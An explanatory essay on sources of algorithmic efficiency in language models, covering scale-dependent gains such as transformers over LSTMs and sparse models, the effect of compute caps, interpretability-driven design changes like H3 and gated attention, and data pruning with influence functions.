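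Before the final run of its Beam model, which has 23.4 billion active weights, Reflection AI tested every proposed change on a series of models of increasing size, from 300 million to 6 billion active weights. It kept the number of training tokens per weight constant, so compute grew with the square of the model's size. A test at 6 billion weights used about a fifteenth of the final run's compute, and one at 500 million used less than a two-thousandth. The company learned little from tests on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

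A ladder also shows whether a gain changes with scale, which outside observers can rarely tell. Ho and colleagues, whose benchmark scale gave the estimate of sixfold progress a year, had too little data to test whether efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, so they assumed that it does.

### Transformers against LSTMs

The best-known experiments on this question start from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues that efficiency improved about threefold a year, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations that produced this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

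They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million weights. Most changes made little difference, and different schedules for the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the activations before each layer instead of after it. Replacing the standard rule for adjusting weights with the newer AdamW gave a gain of 1.67, and rotary positional encoding, which tells the network how far apart two tokens are, gave 1.44.

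The gains also overlapped. Four of the changes that separate a 2017-style transformer from a modern one would have given a 3.55-fold gain if their effects had multiplied, but together they gave a 1.33-fold gain. Ablations probably overstate what individual changes contribute, because they remove one part from a design built around it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T.

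Including the switch from the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, raised the combined gain to 7.9-fold. Unlike a transformer, an LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other research for three things they had not tested: twofold for sparse models, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to 76-fold, about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

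They therefore tested whether the gains grow with scale, using transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports their initial result, in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In the current version of the paper, the figures are 7.9 and 29 at two levels of loss. The fitted curves are

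transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067).

Setting the losses equal shows that the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's grows in proportion to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39,

where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. By contrast, the curves for the 2017-style and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later changes are worth about the same at any scale.

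Gundlach and colleagues identified one more gain that grows with scale, which is the 2022 correction by DeepMind's Chinchilla study to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. Researchers later traced that error to the small size of the 2020 experiments, a failure to count some of the weights, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The last two are mistakes of method that careful analysis could have caught without a larger run.

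At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and gains that don't depend on scale for 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360-fold, 88% of which (measured in logarithms) depends on scale. The total differs between versions of the paper. It was more than 20,000-fold at about 10^23 FLOP in the first version, from November 2025, and 6,930-fold in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

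All these totals are long extrapolations. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so even the current version projects the trend to more than 100,000 times the compute at which anyone tested it. If the projection starts from the loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total falls to 485-fold when the gap between the two exponents is 25% narrower than measured, and rises to 35,860-fold when it is 25% wider. The lower total would leave most of the gain unexplained, and the higher one exceeds the gain to be explained. The LSTM's poor scaling might also partly reflect poor tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. The largest transformer in these experiments was also less than a tenth of the size at which Reflection AI began to get a useful signal.

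The evidence that the advantage grows with compute is stronger than the evidence for its size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without compute scaling. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, almost all of it from the switch to transformers. Experiments of this kind suggest that later improvements in model design helped little at fixed compute.

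Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets or reinforcement learning, which together probably account for many of the gains since 2024, so their experiments do not rule out improvements from either.

### Two sizes of nanoGPT

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether export controls on chips could stop AI progress. They distinguished compute-independent changes, which help about equally at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm at small scale but help at large scale. They tested five changes on nanoGPT, a simple public reimplementation of OpenAI's GPT-2, with models of about 50 million and 110 million weights. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They measured the gain as the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

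| Change | Expected type | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positional encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

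Attention is the part of a transformer in which each token draws information from earlier ones. Sparse attention limits each token to only some of those earlier tokens, and multi-query attention saves memory when people use the model. Both made the smaller model much less efficient to train.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models could keep improving even if the supply of compute froze. Their combined gain of 3.48-fold modestly supports that. Researchers introduced the three changes between 2016 and 2022, so the gain averages about 1.23-fold a year. It also nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size, although the changes are supposed to help equally at any scale.

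The results for the other two changes are weaker still. Their penalty shrank in the larger model, but neither produced a gain above 1, so the experiment did not show the benefit at scale that the label implies. The published figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), so its gain should be at least 1 by the study's definition, but the reported gain is 0.96.

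Counting arithmetic operations can miss efficiency gains that would matter in a slowdown. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but spends less time moving data around the chip's memory. Its FLOP gain is therefore about 1x, or almost no saving, yet it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. That speedup would be very useful to a lab short of chips, but it would not let a lab under a legal limit on FLOP do any more training.

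For the largest innovations, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results instead of their own experiments. They estimate a gain of 20-fold to 50-fold for the transformer and 7-fold to 11-fold for sparse models, compared with about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. Henry Josephson, one of the team, writes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The two research groups agree on this, although Sanderson and colleagues put more weight on the smaller gains that remain available without that much compute.

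### Sparse models as another gain that grows

Researchers usually call sparse models mixture-of-experts models, and their specialised blocks of weights experts. Gundlach and colleagues assumed this design gives a twofold gain at any level of compute, a figure they took from earlier studies. If the gain instead grows with compute, an even larger share of past progress depended on scaling.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models to measure how much more compute a dense model needs to match a sparse one. The sparse model's advantage grew as a smaller fraction of its experts processed each token. It also grew with total training compute, which ranged from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

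From these results they predicted that a model with about 3% of its experts active would be more than seven times as efficient as a dense one at 10^22 FLOP. They checked this by training a sparse model with 0.85 billion active weights and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better while using less than a seventh of the compute.

This is better evidence than the LSTM comparison in one respect, because the researchers tested their extrapolation, which reached about 30 times beyond their earlier experiments. But the test confirms the size of the advantage at one scale and doesn't measure how quickly it grows. According to their fitted formula, each tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage of this design by about a quarter, far less than the 2.4-fold rise for transformers over LSTMs. Forethought cites an older study that found a 20-fold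 advantage at only 10^20 FLOP, so researchers still disagree about the size of the advantage as well as its growth. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyzes theoretically when extra experts mainly give a constant gain instead of improving how a model scales.

### How often a lab measures its progress

Davidson accepts that many gains grow with scale but argues that this distorts companies' estimates of their own progress only slightly. He asks whether AI systems could improve their own software explosively on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters judge this partly from how fast efficiency has risen relative to research effort. If some of the rise came from larger training runs, that part would not continue once compute stopped growing, and the forecasts would be too high.

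The size of the error depends on which older method is the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger sparse transformers becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs but makes no progress relative to dense transformers, which they assume are always half as efficient as sparse ones.

Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with their methods from a few months or a year earlier. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the 2026 methods were 3.3 times as efficient as the 2025 methods, but the training run was also three times as large. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods on the compute used in 2025, 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters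 of the measured progress remains.

The logic is sound because an innovation that was already part of the 2025 methods appears on both sides of the comparison, so its growing advantage cancels out. Only new innovations can inflate the result, and only by as much as their advantage grows when compute triples. The inflation is about 1.5-fold if the advantage grows like that of transformers over LSTMs, and about 1.1-fold if it grows like that of sparse models.

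Davidson's conclusion still depends on how companies measure progress, which they have not disclosed, and he asks them to publish the figures. Anthropic's 2026 gains from relatively small training runs fit his view. The correction also takes the 2026 methods as given, so it can't show whether the company would have found them with smaller or fewer experiments.

### What a slowdown does to the value of an insight

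When scaling slows, a given efficiency gain saves more time, but a gain that depends on scale grows less. The table below compares these effects for three discoveries that each give a 1.3-fold gain today. The first gain stays constant, the second grows with scale as fast as Tian and colleagues' formula implies for sparse models, and the third grows as fast as the gain of transformers over LSTMs. The table lists each gain after three years and how many months earlier it brings a given level of capability, assuming that other software improvements triple efficiency every year in all cases.

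| How the gain changes with compute | Training compute grows 4× a year | Training compute grows 1.5× a year | Training compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.3× (1.3 months) | 1.3× (2.1 months) | 1.3× (2.9 months) |
| Grows like that of sparse models | 2.0× (3.3 months) | 1.5× (3.1 months) | 1.3× (2.9 months) |
| Grows like that of transformers | 6.5× (9.1 months) | 2.1× (5.9 months) | 1.3× (2.9 months) |

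A slowdown more than doubles the value of an insight with a constant gain. For an insight like sparse models, the two effects roughly cancel. An insight like the transformer loses two thirds of its value under a complete freeze, although it would still save as much time as the others. These figures assume that other software keeps tripling efficiency, which is optimistic if much of that progress also depends on scale. If that progress slowed too, every figure in the right-hand columns would rise, and a transformer-like insight would lose less of its value.

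The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on which discoveries remain. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that most past gains in model design came from a few ideas that needed scale. Forethought concludes that a cap on the largest training run would be more effective than people had thought, and that governments would have less need to restrict research into better algorithms. An Epoch AI article says researchers could get around the limit with a new design that gives large gains at today's scale, or with many small improvements that work at any scale. Its author suspects that both are hard, since otherwise researchers would probably have found them already.

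A lab capped at 10^26 FLOP would keep the full advantage that transformers and sparse models have at that size, and would lose only the further gains that come with more compute.

A shortage of compute for experiments creates a different problem, because ideas that help only at large scale look poor in small tests. A lab that judged sparse attention by its result in the 50-million-weight nanoGPT would have rejected it. Forethought argues that larger experiments reduce the need for research judgement, since even a clumsily built transformer easily beats an LSTM once both are large enough. By the same reasoning, a lab limited to small experiments needs more judgement, and understanding models is one source of it.

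Larger academic experiments don't always solve this problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in the same series that trained models of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and found that most differences in standard scores disappeared once every design was carefully tuned. The researchers instead built artificial training tasks that isolate abilities such as reasoning and recall in models with fewer than 100 million weights. The designs performed differently on these tasks, and the results led the researchers to a new component called Canon layers. Labs could use tests like these during a shortage, provided that what works on the artificial tasks also works in large models trained on ordinary text.

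None of these experiments varied how researchers found an innovation. Each measured the gain from a known improvement, which would be the same whether the improvement came from studying a trained network or from trying many formulas. Potts credits newer positional schemes to interpretability in a broad sense, and rotary encoding is one of them. Its measured gain at fixed compute, between 1.35 and 1.87, gives an idea of how much one good insight of that kind can help, though Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens and expect the gain to depend on length. To test whether studying models leads to such improvements faster than trial and error, a lab could give two teams the same compute and let only one of them study the models' internals.

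## Architecture and efficiency gains found by studying trained models

Without a contest between two such teams, the evidence on what model understanding adds comes from case histories. In these, researchers describe what they saw inside a trained model, what they changed, and how much better or cheaper the next model was. The order of events matters because people often find an improvement by trial and error and explain it afterwards.

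### Induction heads and the H3 layer

The case that worried safety researchers in 2023 began with induction heads, which Anthropic researchers had described in 2022. A head is one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer. For each token, it computes a query, and for each earlier token, a key and a value. It compares the query with every key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

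Suppose a text mentions "Dr Vance" and later reaches "Dr" again. An attention head in an early layer has already copied the identity of each token into the activations of the next one, so the activations at "Vance" record that "Dr" came first. At the second "Dr", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches this record. It puts most of its attention weight on "Vance" and copies that token forward as the prediction. The two heads can do this for almost any pair of tokens, so a model can pick up a pattern that occurs only in its current input.

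State space models are a rival to attention. They read a text in order and update a memory of fixed size:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i.

Here u_i is the input at token i, x_i is the memory and y_i is the output, and the matrices are usually learned in training. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for attention it grows with the square of the length. But state space models predicted language worse than transformers did, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the research on induction heads to find out why.

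Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In associative recall, the model reads key-value pairs and then one of the keys, as in "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and has to answer 2. In the induction task, it has to recall what followed a special token. Attention solved both perfectly. On the induction task, where guessing scores 5%, the state space models S4D and Gated State Spaces scored 35.6% and 6.8%. The researchers concluded that these state space models struggled to remember what came after a given event and to compare tokens across the text.

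They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both abilities. Its output is

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V are three projections of the input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The shift part remembers the last few tokens. Multiplying its output by V lets a value through only if the right key came just before it. The diagonal part stores that value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by Q releases it when the key appears again. H3 scored 100% on the induction task and 99.8% on associative recall. Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens of web text.

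| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat it. But the older Gated State Spaces layer, which had failed the recall tests, did almost as well when it was also given two attention layers to handle recall. The insight from induction heads therefore explains only a small part of the best result. Fu, Dao and colleagues (*H3*, 2023) also tested larger hybrids, and reported a perplexity of 5.4 for one with 2.7 billion weights, against 5.7 for the transformer GPT-Neo. Their hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

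A LessWrong post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as the first real example of interpretability contributing to capabilities. Its author doubted that H3 would shorten AI timelines much or become the state of the art, but H3 led him or her to take the risks of publishing more seriously. One commenter replied that other researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that none of these had lasted as models were scaled up.

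Evidence from the next year supported the commenter. For *Zoology* (2023), researchers at Stanford and two other universities trained 17 models and found that the best attention-free designs of this family still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Weaker recall of information from earlier in the text explained 82% of the gap. On an associative recall task, an attention model with 70 million weights beat an attention-free one with 1.4 billion.

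The H3 layer did not become standard, but hybrids have spread. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists several current families, including Nemotron-H and Zamba2, which use a state space layer called Mamba-2. Tri Dao, a lead author of H3, also co-wrote Mamba-2, but that doesn't establish that induction heads shaped its design. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 puts one layer of full attention after every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a linear form of attention with a fixed-size memory.

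Recall tests have stayed in use longer than the layer they inspired. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reports that the Qwen team preferred Gated DeltaNet to Mamba-2 because Gated DeltaNet learned better from context. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model with seven linear layers per attention layer loses recall, a model with one wastes memory, and three teams independently settled on a three-to-one ratio.

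### Attention sinks and outlier activations

Because attention weights have to add up to one, a head with no useful token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. In trained transformers, much of it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named this the attention sink in 2023. In a model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

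Attending to the sink token reduces the weight on all other tokens and adds almost nothing to the output, because the sink usually has a very small value vector. If the sink takes 80% of the weight and contributes nothing, the head's output shrinks to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The network can therefore strengthen or weaken a head's output by changing how much weight the sink receives.

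Sink tokens often carry massive activations too. In one large Qwen3 model, two of the first token's activations exceed 1,000, orders of magnitude above ordinary values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) cites evidence that such outliers become more pronounced as models grow, and notes that they cause problems when developers train or run models in low-precision numbers. A four-bit number has 16 possible values. If those values are spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, they lie about 133 apart, and an ordinary activation of 1 or 2 rounds to the same value as zero.

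These observations led to efficiency gains without a larger model. Xiao and colleagues showed that a model that keeps only the most recent tokens in memory loses its sink and breaks down, but can process an endless stream of text if it also keeps the first few tokens. Engineers who compress models learned to treat the outlier activations separately. In 2023 Bondarenko and colleagues added a gate to the network that lets a head switch itself off without a sink, which reduced the outliers in text encoders such as BERT and in vision models.

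### Gated attention

The Qwen team tested gates at scale in 2025. In their best variant, the network multiplies the output Y of each head by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token's activations X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where W is a small matrix of learned weights and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On a sparse model with 15 billion weights and 400 billion training tokens, the gate lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Spending the same number of extra weights on more attention heads only lowered it to 5.953. The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average peak activation fell from 1,053 to 94. Training took less than 2% longer, although *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that the gate also uses more memory in pretraining.

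The gate also helped with long texts. Developers can rescale a model's rotary encoding so that it can read more text than it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues extended two models from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 this way. On a retrieval test at 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 31.65 and the gated model 58.82. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model's sinks depend on the old position signal and can't adapt to the new one, but they offer no rigorous proof.

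The Qwen team found the gate by comparing more than thirty variants, and only then studied the trained models to explain why some performed best. Their analysis shows that removing the sink was only part of the benefit. When they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, the sink stayed almost as strong as before, at 45.1% of attention, but perplexity fell to 5.900, a drop that was nearly half of the full gain. They attribute this part to the extra non-linearity, which makes each head more expressive.

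NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning conference, gave the work a best-paper award, and its committee expected developers to adopt the idea widely. The Qwen team had already put the gate into Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, and in February 2026 it used the hybrid design in Qwen3.5. That model has 397 billion weights, 17 billion of which are active for each token (Hugging Face, *Qwen3.5*, 2026).

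### From an explanation to a new component

In the next step, the explanation came before the change. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that in four models, a few fixed positions in the list of activations hold large values for nearly every token. They called these residual sinks and proposed that they also control the size of the other activations. Before each block, the network divides all the activations by their root mean square. If 999 activations have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100, the divisor is 3.3, and the 999 shrink to 0.3.

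If outliers provide this rescaling, removing them without a replacement should hurt training. The team tested this on models with two billion weights, trained on 120 billion tokens. When they capped activations at 100, training diverged. When they replaced the normalisation with a function that treats each activation separately, outliers nearly vanished, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. Adding a small gate after the normalisation to do the rescaling explicitly should make the outliers unnecessary. In a model that already had gated attention, adding this second gate cut the peak activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss, from 1.957 to 1.951.

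The second gate is now part of a production model. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it by training two otherwise identical models, one with the gate and one without, at three times the best learning rate. The loss spiked 32 times per 10,000 steps without the gate and 3.2 times with it. They then merged the gate into a wider residual stream, the channel that carries information from layer to layer, and trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with no loss spikes.

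That model matches or beats its predecessor on 8 of 14 benchmarks and trails by at most 2.6 points on the others, with about a ninth of the training computation. Only a little of this saving can come from the gate. In the team's tests, widening the residual stream lowered the loss by 0.021, and all their additions to the wider stream, including the gate, lowered it by only another 0.006. The model also uses a different optimiser and large lookup tables for short phrases, has a third as many active weights, and was trained on a third as many tokens. The gate mainly made training more stable, which helped the team use a higher learning rate.

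The Qwen3.8 team also used an interpretability tool in the strict sense. They calculated how much of each block's input came from each earlier block, and compared 780 such paths with those in a model of the older design. One branch of the wider stream carried information from the first layer across more than ten layers, while the other three carried information only between nearby layers. The team had already found that the extra width worked, and this analysis showed what it was for. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a runner-up at the same NeurIPS, uses a toy model from Anthropic's interpretability research to argue that larger models predict better because they can pack overlapping features with less interference. This explanation could help researchers foresee when scaling laws will break down, but it does not itself make training more efficient.

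### Registers

Vision transformers treat an image as a grid of patches. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues observed that these networks used some redundant patches as storage for attention. Adding spare tokens for this purpose, which they called registers, improved the models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a similar method, a learned sink that can absorb attention. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that it removes both attention sinks and massive activations from the real tokens, though residual sinks remain. So at least two leading developers now build in a fix for sinks. Whether others do is unknown, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their strongest models.

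### The gains in training compute

None of these researchers reports a compute-equivalent gain, but the 2025 gating experiments allow a rough estimate. The team trained the same ordinary 1.7-billion-weight model on 400 billion and on 3.5 trillion tokens. With 8.75 times the compute, the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell from 2.015 to 1.821. That is a drop of 0.089 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Dividing a gate's improvement in loss by 0.089 therefore gives the natural logarithm of its compute-equivalent gain.

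| Comparison | Perplexity | Rough gain | Months of compute growth at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse 15B model, 400 billion tokens | 6.026 to 5.761 | 1.66× | 4.4 |
| The same, against a baseline with equal extra weights | 5.953 to 5.761 | 1.44× | 3.2 |
| Dense 1.7B model, 400 billion tokens | 7.499 to 7.404 | 1.15× | 1.2 |
| Dense 1.7B model, 3.5 trillion tokens | 6.180 to 6.130 | 1.10× | 0.8 |

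The slope for the first two rows comes from a different kind of model, so those rows are less reliable. The slope was also measured by adding tokens to a model of fixed size, which uses compute less efficiently than increasing tokens and model size together, so all the figures are probably too high. Even uncorrected, they lie within or below the range found for rotary encoding in the previous section's experiments. The small gate after the normalisation lowered the loss by 0.006, which corresponds to about 1.07×, barely above the 5% that Reflection AI treats as noise.

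A year of fourfold compute growth contributes far more than any of these changes. If other software also improves threefold a year, the gate's gain equals two weeks to two and a half months of progress. If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year and other software keeps improving at the same rate, the gain equals three weeks to four months of progress.

Because the slope measures the effect of extra tokens, the figures are also estimates of how much text a lab saves. In a data-limited slowdown, a gate that gets 1.1 times as much out of the same text would help about as much as a 10% larger collection. The benefit of stabler training is harder to measure this way. When the loss spikes badly, a lab may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the run, and the wasted steps could count toward a strict FLOP cap.

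Comparisons of whole training recipes show much larger savings. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3-Next used 9.3% of the compute of Qwen3-32B and performed better, but Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, writes that it underperformed the older model in practice. Either way, the saving also comes from the sparse design, the linear layers and other changes, so it is weak evidence of how much studying model internals contributed.

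### Savings at inference

Other gains reduce the memory and data movement needed to run a trained model. A transformer stores the key and value of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the length of the text. Only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5 need such a cache, so the cache takes about 25% as much memory as in an ordinary design. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the gates keep activations within a narrow range, so the team could store the residual stream in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This halved the data moved for that part of the model, with almost no loss in quality.

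Using less compute for inference doesn't directly improve a model, but it frees chips for research. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab, 19% of compute serves customers and 64% goes to capabilities research. If serving took half as much compute and demand stayed the same, the lab could raise its research compute by 15%. That increase equals six weeks of growth if research compute triples every year, or four months if it grows 1.5-fold a year. More efficient generation also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

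The kind of slowdown therefore determines which savings matter most. Storing activations in fewer bits, like FlashAttention, would help a lab short of chips but not one under a FLOP cap. A gate that lowers the loss for the same FLOP would help both, though under a limit on pretraining loss, the lower loss would count against that limit.

### What it costs to look inside

Studying models also takes compute, in widely varying amounts. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, each of Fu and colleagues' 125-million-weight test models took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the two-layer tests that pointed to H3 took far less. The twenty or so sparse models in the 2025 gating comparison took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half as much as the pretraining of Qwen3-Next. The NeurIPS committee said that only a team with industrial-scale computing could have done that work. The main experiments on residual sinks, which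 used 22 configurations of a smaller model, took about a quarter as much compute as the gating comparison.

The tools most associated with interpretability also take compute. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a layer with 5,000 activations and a dictionary of a million features, the autoencoder has about 10^10 weights, and training it on ten billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Training one for each of 60 layers takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 20,000 hours on one H100. That is 0.04% of a 10^26 FLOP training run, so a large lab could spare the compute even in a shortage, but a university group might not be able to. A dictionary of 16 million features would take 16 times as much compute.

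Scale may also make models easier or harder to interpret. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) studies models that the company trains to be interpretable by labelling the training data with more than 33,000 concepts and routing predictions through a module that represents them. Four measures of interpretability improved across a thousandfold increase in training compute. More weights mainly helped the module detect concepts and keep them separate, while more data mainly helped the learned concepts match the meanings people gave them. This suggests that a freeze on model size and a shortage of text would each hold back a different part of interpretability. But the company is assessing its own method, and ordinary models may behave differently. Larger models are usually expected to be harder to interpret, because they pack more features into the same space.

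A compute shortage would therefore first limit outside researchers and any lab team that has to train dozens of models to test an explanation. A cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose could have the opposite effect, because it would move some of the freed chips to safety research.

### The ideas that did not work

Potts's examples of successful insight include H3, a related design called BASED, register tokens, and an image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus improved in 2013 after working out which parts of an image drove its answers. These examples do not show how many similar attempts failed, because researchers rarely publish observations that led nowhere.

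The Qwen3.8 team reported one failed efficiency change in unusual detail. They noticed that two of the four branches in the widened residual stream usually dominated, so they had each block read only those two to reduce memory traffic. Pretraining loss and benchmarks barely changed, but the model was clearly worse after the later stages of training, so they dropped the change. They had been wrong to infer that blocks could ignore the other two branches, and they learned this only by running the later stages. A lab short of compute for experiments would be more tempted to skip that check.

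Authors may also overstate what an insight contributed. Neural networks have used gates since the LSTM of 1997, and several teams had added them to attention before the Qwen team explained their effect on attention sinks. A broad sweep of variants would probably have found the 2025 gate anyway. The gate after the normalisation is a better example of a gain from insight, because the team predicted its effect from a theory of outliers, but on its own it lowered the loss by less than 1%. The commenter's claim in the H3 discussion that no such advance had persisted with scaling is no longer true, since both gates are in large production models. But the measured gains are small enough that a lab without them would fall behind by months at most.

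## Choosing training data by studying what models learn from it

In small training runs, better data has raised efficiency more than better model design. Understanding models might therefore bring larger gains if labs could use it to choose training text than it has through gates and similar design changes.

Data selection means choosing part of a large pool of text and discarding the rest. A cap on training compute gives a lab more reason to do this, because it limits the number of tokens a model of a given size can train on. The model can then learn more only by learning more from each token. A lab that is short of text faces a harder choice, because every document it discards makes the shortage worse.

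### How pruning could beat the power law

As a model trains on more examples, its error usually falls as a power of their number P:

error ∝ P^(−ν).

The exponent ν is small. For one large language model it was 0.095, so ten times as much text cut the loss by only about a fifth. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) suspected that many examples are redundant and asked whether a well-chosen subset could do better.

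Sorscher and colleagues studied the perceptron, a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, learns from the labels. With randomly chosen examples, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, which is a slow power law. When the researchers kept only the hardest examples from a larger pool, the ones closest to the boundary between yes and no, the error fell exponentially at first and then returned to the power law. It kept falling exponentially only if they discarded a larger share of the pool as the pool grew.

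This works only with a large pool and an accurate ranking of examples by difficulty. If the pool is small, keeping the hardest examples is worse than choosing at random, and it is better to keep the easiest, from which the model can learn the rough outline of the task. The ranking comes from a briefly trained student, whose boundary differs from the teacher's. If the two boundaries are 10 degrees apart, discarding more than 76% of a very large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 54%.

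Image classifiers behaved as the theory predicted, but the practical gains were modest. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, most existing methods for ranking images did poorly, and the best allowed only about 20% of the images to be discarded without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score generally fails when researchers keep 30% or less of the data, which is where an exponential gain would help most.

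### How influence methods work

Researchers rank text for a language model by trying to estimate how the model would differ if it had been trained without each document. Retraining the model once for every document is impractical, so they use influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017.

The calculation starts from an output of interest, such as the model's loss on a test question z′. The gradient of that loss is a list with one number per weight, giving the change in the loss when that weight rises slightly. The researcher computes the same kind of list for a training document z. If the two lists point the same way, a training step on z also lowers the loss on z′. The full formula adds a correction for curvature:

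influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is a gradient, and H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves more sharply, the same change in the weights raises the loss on the rest of the training data more, so one document can't move them as far.

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for the test question is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (2, 0) and document B has (0, 1). Without the curvature correction, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, dividing by it gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 2, so the ranking reverses.

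A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10^18 entries, so every practical method approximates it. The methods that use the least compute ignore curvature and compare gradients directly. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves, and K-FAC breaks it into small blocks for each layer. Both need an extra pass over the training data.

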